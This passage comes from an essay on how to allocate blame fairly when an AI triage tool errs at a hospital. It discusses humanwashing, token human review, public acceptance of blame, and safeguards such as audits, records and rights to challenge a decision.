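Baum and colleagues also describe who may demand an explanation. In their research group example, the agent kept declining a student's requests for supervision. The student has standing to demand an explanation from the researcher, because supervising students is part of the researcher's job. The student keeps that standing even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent ranked the requests as it did. The stroke patient's family has similar standing at the hospital.

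The practical and principled arguments usually support the same measures, but they lead to different conclusions when people are content with an injustice. If a sham inquiry satisfies everyone, the hospital has little practical reason to change it, but it still has a principled one, because the nurse and the family are entitled to a real inquiry.

### Four combinations

Whether an allocation of blame is adequate and whether people accept it can vary independently. The table gives a hospital example of each combination.

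| | People accept the allocation | People reject the allocation |
|---|---|---|
| It is adequate | An outside inquiry finds that the nurse had time to read the patient's notes but spent it on a personal call. It publishes its evidence, and the family and staff agree that the nurse is to blame. | The board's own inquiry correctly finds that nobody was careless but publishes only this conclusion. The family thinks the hospital is protecting itself. |
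| It is inadequate | The hospital blames a nurse who had eight seconds to approve each rank. The family had heard that a nurse checks every patient, so they think this is fair. | The hospital blames the same nurse, but a colleague tells a newspaper about the eight seconds, and the other nurses refuse to approve any more ranks. |

The family's suspicion of the board's own inquiry is mistaken but reasonable, because a hospital that was hiding something would also have published only its conclusion. In the last example, the nurses' refusal disrupts the ward, but it may also force the hospital to change a dangerous job.

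When people accept an inadequate allocation, there is no such pressure. The family has someone to blame, the board has avoided scrutiny, and even the nurse may believe that a better nurse would have caught the error, so the next nurse will have the same eight seconds.

### Whether a human makes a decision seem legitimate

Several experiments suggest that people find the presence of a human reassuring in itself. If so, they are more likely to accept an inadequate arrangement that includes one.

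Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, compared decisions made by EU politicians, by an AI system, and by politicians passing an AI system's proposals. According to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), the German participants consistently saw decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. They considered AI more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them.

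Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, measured how much people value a human compared with other safeguards. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. They varied the systems' features at random to estimate how much each one affected the choice.

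| Change to the hiring system | Average rise in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the decision with AI's help, instead of AI alone | 27.2 |
| A human will review a rejection on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants receive a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
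| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Job seekers therefore valued adding a human about as much as preventing two thirds of the wrongful rejections. They valued the right to have a human review a rejection about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If they had wanted the review only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when the system made more of them.

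This is some evidence that people value being able to challenge a decision for its own sake, as we would expect from the principled argument. Wang and colleagues point out other explanations. For example, applicants may have doubted that a review would work well at an organization whose system made so many errors.

In some of the systems, AI rejected applicants first and a human chose among the rest. Job seekers liked this arrangement only 3 points less than one in which AI made suggestions and a human decided, and the difference did not grow when AI made more mistakes. This result is less encouraging, because a human who sees only the applicants AI has passed cannot reconsider anyone it wrongly rejected.

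Wang and colleagues also found that job seekers rated their willingness to apply to employers that use AI in hiring at 3.24 on a five-point scale, but rated the legitimacy of the practice at 2.85. People who need a job may go along with a system they distrust. A patient having a stroke has even less choice, so a hospital cannot conclude that patients accept its AI tool just because they come for treatment.

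These experiments measured what people think of a decision or a system, not whether they would accept an allocation of blame after someone had died. A bereaved family might care less about whether a human was involved than about what that human did.

### Reassurance without control

Suppose a poster in the hospital's waiting room promises that a nurse checks every decision. This is true in a sense, because a nurse has eight seconds to press "approve" for each rank. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) applies its title to language like this, which puts an AI system in the best light by mentioning a human without disclosing how little the human may do. The comparison is with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are.

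In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) call a similar mismatch *skeuomorphic humanity*. A skeuomorph is a design that keeps the look of something it has replaced, like the picture of a button on a phone screen. One of their examples is an official at a vehicle licensing office who will not depart from a script, however unreasonable the result. People talking to a human expect that a good argument might help. A stroke patient's daughter could spend ten minutes pleading with a nurse who cannot change the queue, instead of looking for a doctor.

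In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* asks readers to choose between two imaginary hospitals that use a tool called DocBot to plan treatment. One relies on DocBot alone, while at the other a doctor reviews each plan. People may prefer the second because they assume that the doctor can catch mistakes, explain the plan, listen to objections and take responsibility for the result. All of these assumptions could be false. Suppose DocBot's diagnoses are right for 90 patients in 100 and the doctor's for 80. If the doctor always substituted their own diagnosis, errors would double from 10 to 20. To improve on DocBot, the doctor has to know which disagreements to act on.

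*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) shows that people can feel more reassured without being more accurate. In its experiment, 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted American pupils' results in a maths test, using estimates from either an algorithm or another person. They knew that both sources were equally accurate on average. When participants had to accept the estimate unchanged, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, that share rose by 7 percentage points, and their average confidence in their predictions rose from 41 to 48 out of 100.

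But the students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust the estimates with the largest errors, and tended to change them less when they did. A trained nurse who can look at the patient has advantages that these students lacked. Still, the students' added confidence did not mean they had improved the predictions.

Wilson and colleagues argue that the law encourages humanwashing, because an organization that says a human took part may hope to avoid Europe's protections against solely automated decisions. However, Brennan-Marquez and colleagues quote guidance from European data protection authorities that a token human is not enough, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Under that guidance, the patients would still have the protections, but they may not know to claim them if they believe the poster.

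After a death, the same belief affects whom people blame. A family that thinks a nurse checked the patient's rank will naturally conclude that the nurse was careless, and may never ask the board how much time it allowed for each check. This puts the nurse in a moral crumple zone. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also see a harm to democracy, because the public cannot properly debate whether to automate a decision that it thinks humans still make.

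The opposite mismatch, which they call *faux automation*, occurs when a system seems automatic but people secretly do some of the work. They describe a delivery robot in California that received directions every few seconds from workers in Colombia. If a hospital's "AI triage" worked like this, a family might blame the algorithm for an overworked contractor's mistake, and nobody would look into the contractor's working conditions.

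Brennan-Marquez and colleagues allow that a machine that seems human may sometimes be ideal. A sick or elderly person may feel better with a care robot that has a human manner. A triage tool with a kind voice can also comfort patients without leading them to believe that a nurse has assessed them. That false belief would deprive them of the chance to object.

Wilson and colleagues suggest detecting humanwashing by asking what effect the human has on the decisions and whether there is any evidence of that effect. A test with simulated patients would provide such evidence. If the nurses rarely corrected dangerously low ranks in the test, the poster would be misleading even if the board had believed it.

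### If the public is wrong

One worry about perceived adequacy is that people's intuitions about blame may be mistaken. For instance, some people blame machines, though on most philosophical accounts today's machines cannot deserve blame. If the hospital wanted an allocation that everyone found natural, it might blame the tool and excuse the board.

Public acceptance does not make an allocation of blame fair, so the hospital should first rule out any arrangement that blames people who do not deserve it. If several arrangements remain, it can choose the one that people find easiest to accept. This order matters because the practical argument for seeking acceptance, taken alone, could justify dismissing an innocent nurse to calm an angry town. *The limits of procedural justice* makes the related point that police tactics that win compliance still need moral and legal scrutiny.

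People's opinions are also easy to manipulate, as the poster shows. The hospital can guard against this by giving weight only to acceptance that would survive full disclosure. It could show a group of patients and nurses exactly what the nurse sees, and for how long, then ask whether they would think it fair to blame the nurse for a missed stroke. This would apply Rawls's condition in practice. Whoever runs the demonstration could still skew it by choosing what to include, so someone independent of the hospital should run it.

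Finally, attitudes towards human involvement will probably shift as people become more familiar with AI, according to In-Mind. In Sele and Chugunova's 2021 experiment, Zurich students already preferred the algorithm's estimates. In *Human Trust in AI* (2026), a survey of recent experiments, Irlenbusch finds that the evidence challenges simple accounts of an aversion to algorithms. But the job seekers Wang and colleagues studied in 2026 still greatly valued having a human decide.

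A hospital that designed its triage around people's opinions in one year might therefore have to redesign it a few years later. It would do better to ask people again from time to time, and to rely mostly on features it has other reasons to provide. For example, a right to challenge a bad rank would still protect patients even if they stopped caring whether a human had approved the rank.

### Choosing a remedy

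When an arrangement is inadequate, the hospital has to redesign it, whatever people think of it, because a better explanation won't fix it. If the nurse has eight seconds for each rank, an honest explanation will show people that the job is impossible, and pretending otherwise is humanwashing. The hospital has to either change the job or stop blaming the nurse for the errors.

When an arrangement is adequate but people reject it, the natural remedy is to explain it. Suppose careful trials showed that having nurses review every rank the tool assigned slowed triage, so that five patients a year died while waiting, compared with four when the tool worked alone. The hospital drops the review, and local people are outraged that a computer decides who waits. The hospital could publish the trials and say who is responsible for the tool.

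If that failed, the hospital might consider bringing the review back. This would lead to about one more death a year, so it makes sense only if distrust does more harm than that, perhaps because frightened patients stay at home.

The hospital might spend less if it let the tool rank everyone but gave any patient or relative the right to an immediate second look from a nurse, because nurses would have to examine far fewer people. Job seekers valued a review on request a little more than half as much as having a human make every decision. The hospital would need to test whether patients who cannot speak for themselves lose out.

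A new design or an explanation of the old one will not satisfy a family that wants to blame someone for a death that was nobody's fault. The hospital can offer answers and compensation, but it should refuse to blame anyone. Some families will still feel a retribution gap that the hospital cannot fairly close.

Answers and money are the wrong remedy when somebody is to blame. A board that launched the tool despite a warning should not be able to buy the family's silence. The family might well accept, but other patients and the nurse would still have an interest in knowing the truth.

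### Conditions for acceptance

People may be more likely to accept a fair allocation of blame if those it affects can voice their views. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, built a system in which an AI interviewer collected people's experiences of a policy issue, and others could explore these experiences alongside predicted support for the policy. In an experiment with 181 people, exploring the experiences increased trust and perceived legitimacy, even though every participant faced decisions that went against their own preferences. The hospital could similarly ask patients and nurses who should answer for the tool before it goes live, and publish what they say.

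Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which having a say made people judge a procedure fairer even when it came too late to change the decision. This may show that people value respect, or it may warn that a consultation can pacify them without giving them any influence. To avoid this, the hospital should consult people while it can still change its plans, and tell them what it changed. The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) recommends thinking of society as a whole, not only an operator, as part of the loop.

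People also need to understand the roles. Since laypeople hardly seem to distinguish a human "in the loop" from a human "on the loop", patients would learn little from a notice that used either phrase. It would be more useful to tell them that the nurse can read their notes, has two minutes to do so and can move them up the queue.

Those roles should give people power in proportion to the blame they may face. Observers may not notice when a role fails to do this, because many will blame a nurse just because the nurse had a button to press. The hospital therefore has to check whether the nurse has enough time, information and authority, rather than wait for complaints.

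Whether an allocation of blame is seen to be fair may also depend on evidence that outsiders can check. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, warn that the organization that has to explain a decision often does not hold the records it needs. Businesses commonly log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not which version of the model was running or which settings and thresholds shaped the result. Suppose the supplier updated the triage tool the week before the stroke patient died and kept no record of the change. Even an honest hospital could then be unable to show whether it was at fault. The hospital should require such records in its contract with the supplier, because it can't recreate them after a death.

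The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment valued an independent audit least of the safeguards. This is understandable, since an audit gives no individual applicant a second chance. But an audit of many patients' cases might reveal that the tool keeps missing strokes, a pattern no single family could discover. Popularity is therefore a poor guide to which safeguards matter most, and the hospital should pay for audits even if patients take little interest in them.

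Lastly, people need a way to challenge the allocation. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that debates about human oversight usually focus on the operator and neglect whether the person subject to a decision can understand and question it. Baum and colleagues add that people can contest a decision only if an institution recognizes their right to do so and they have the resources to use it. For the stroke patient's family, this might mean access to the records and an independent expert who can interpret them. The nurse needs the same access, and should be able to appeal to someone who had no part in choosing the tool.
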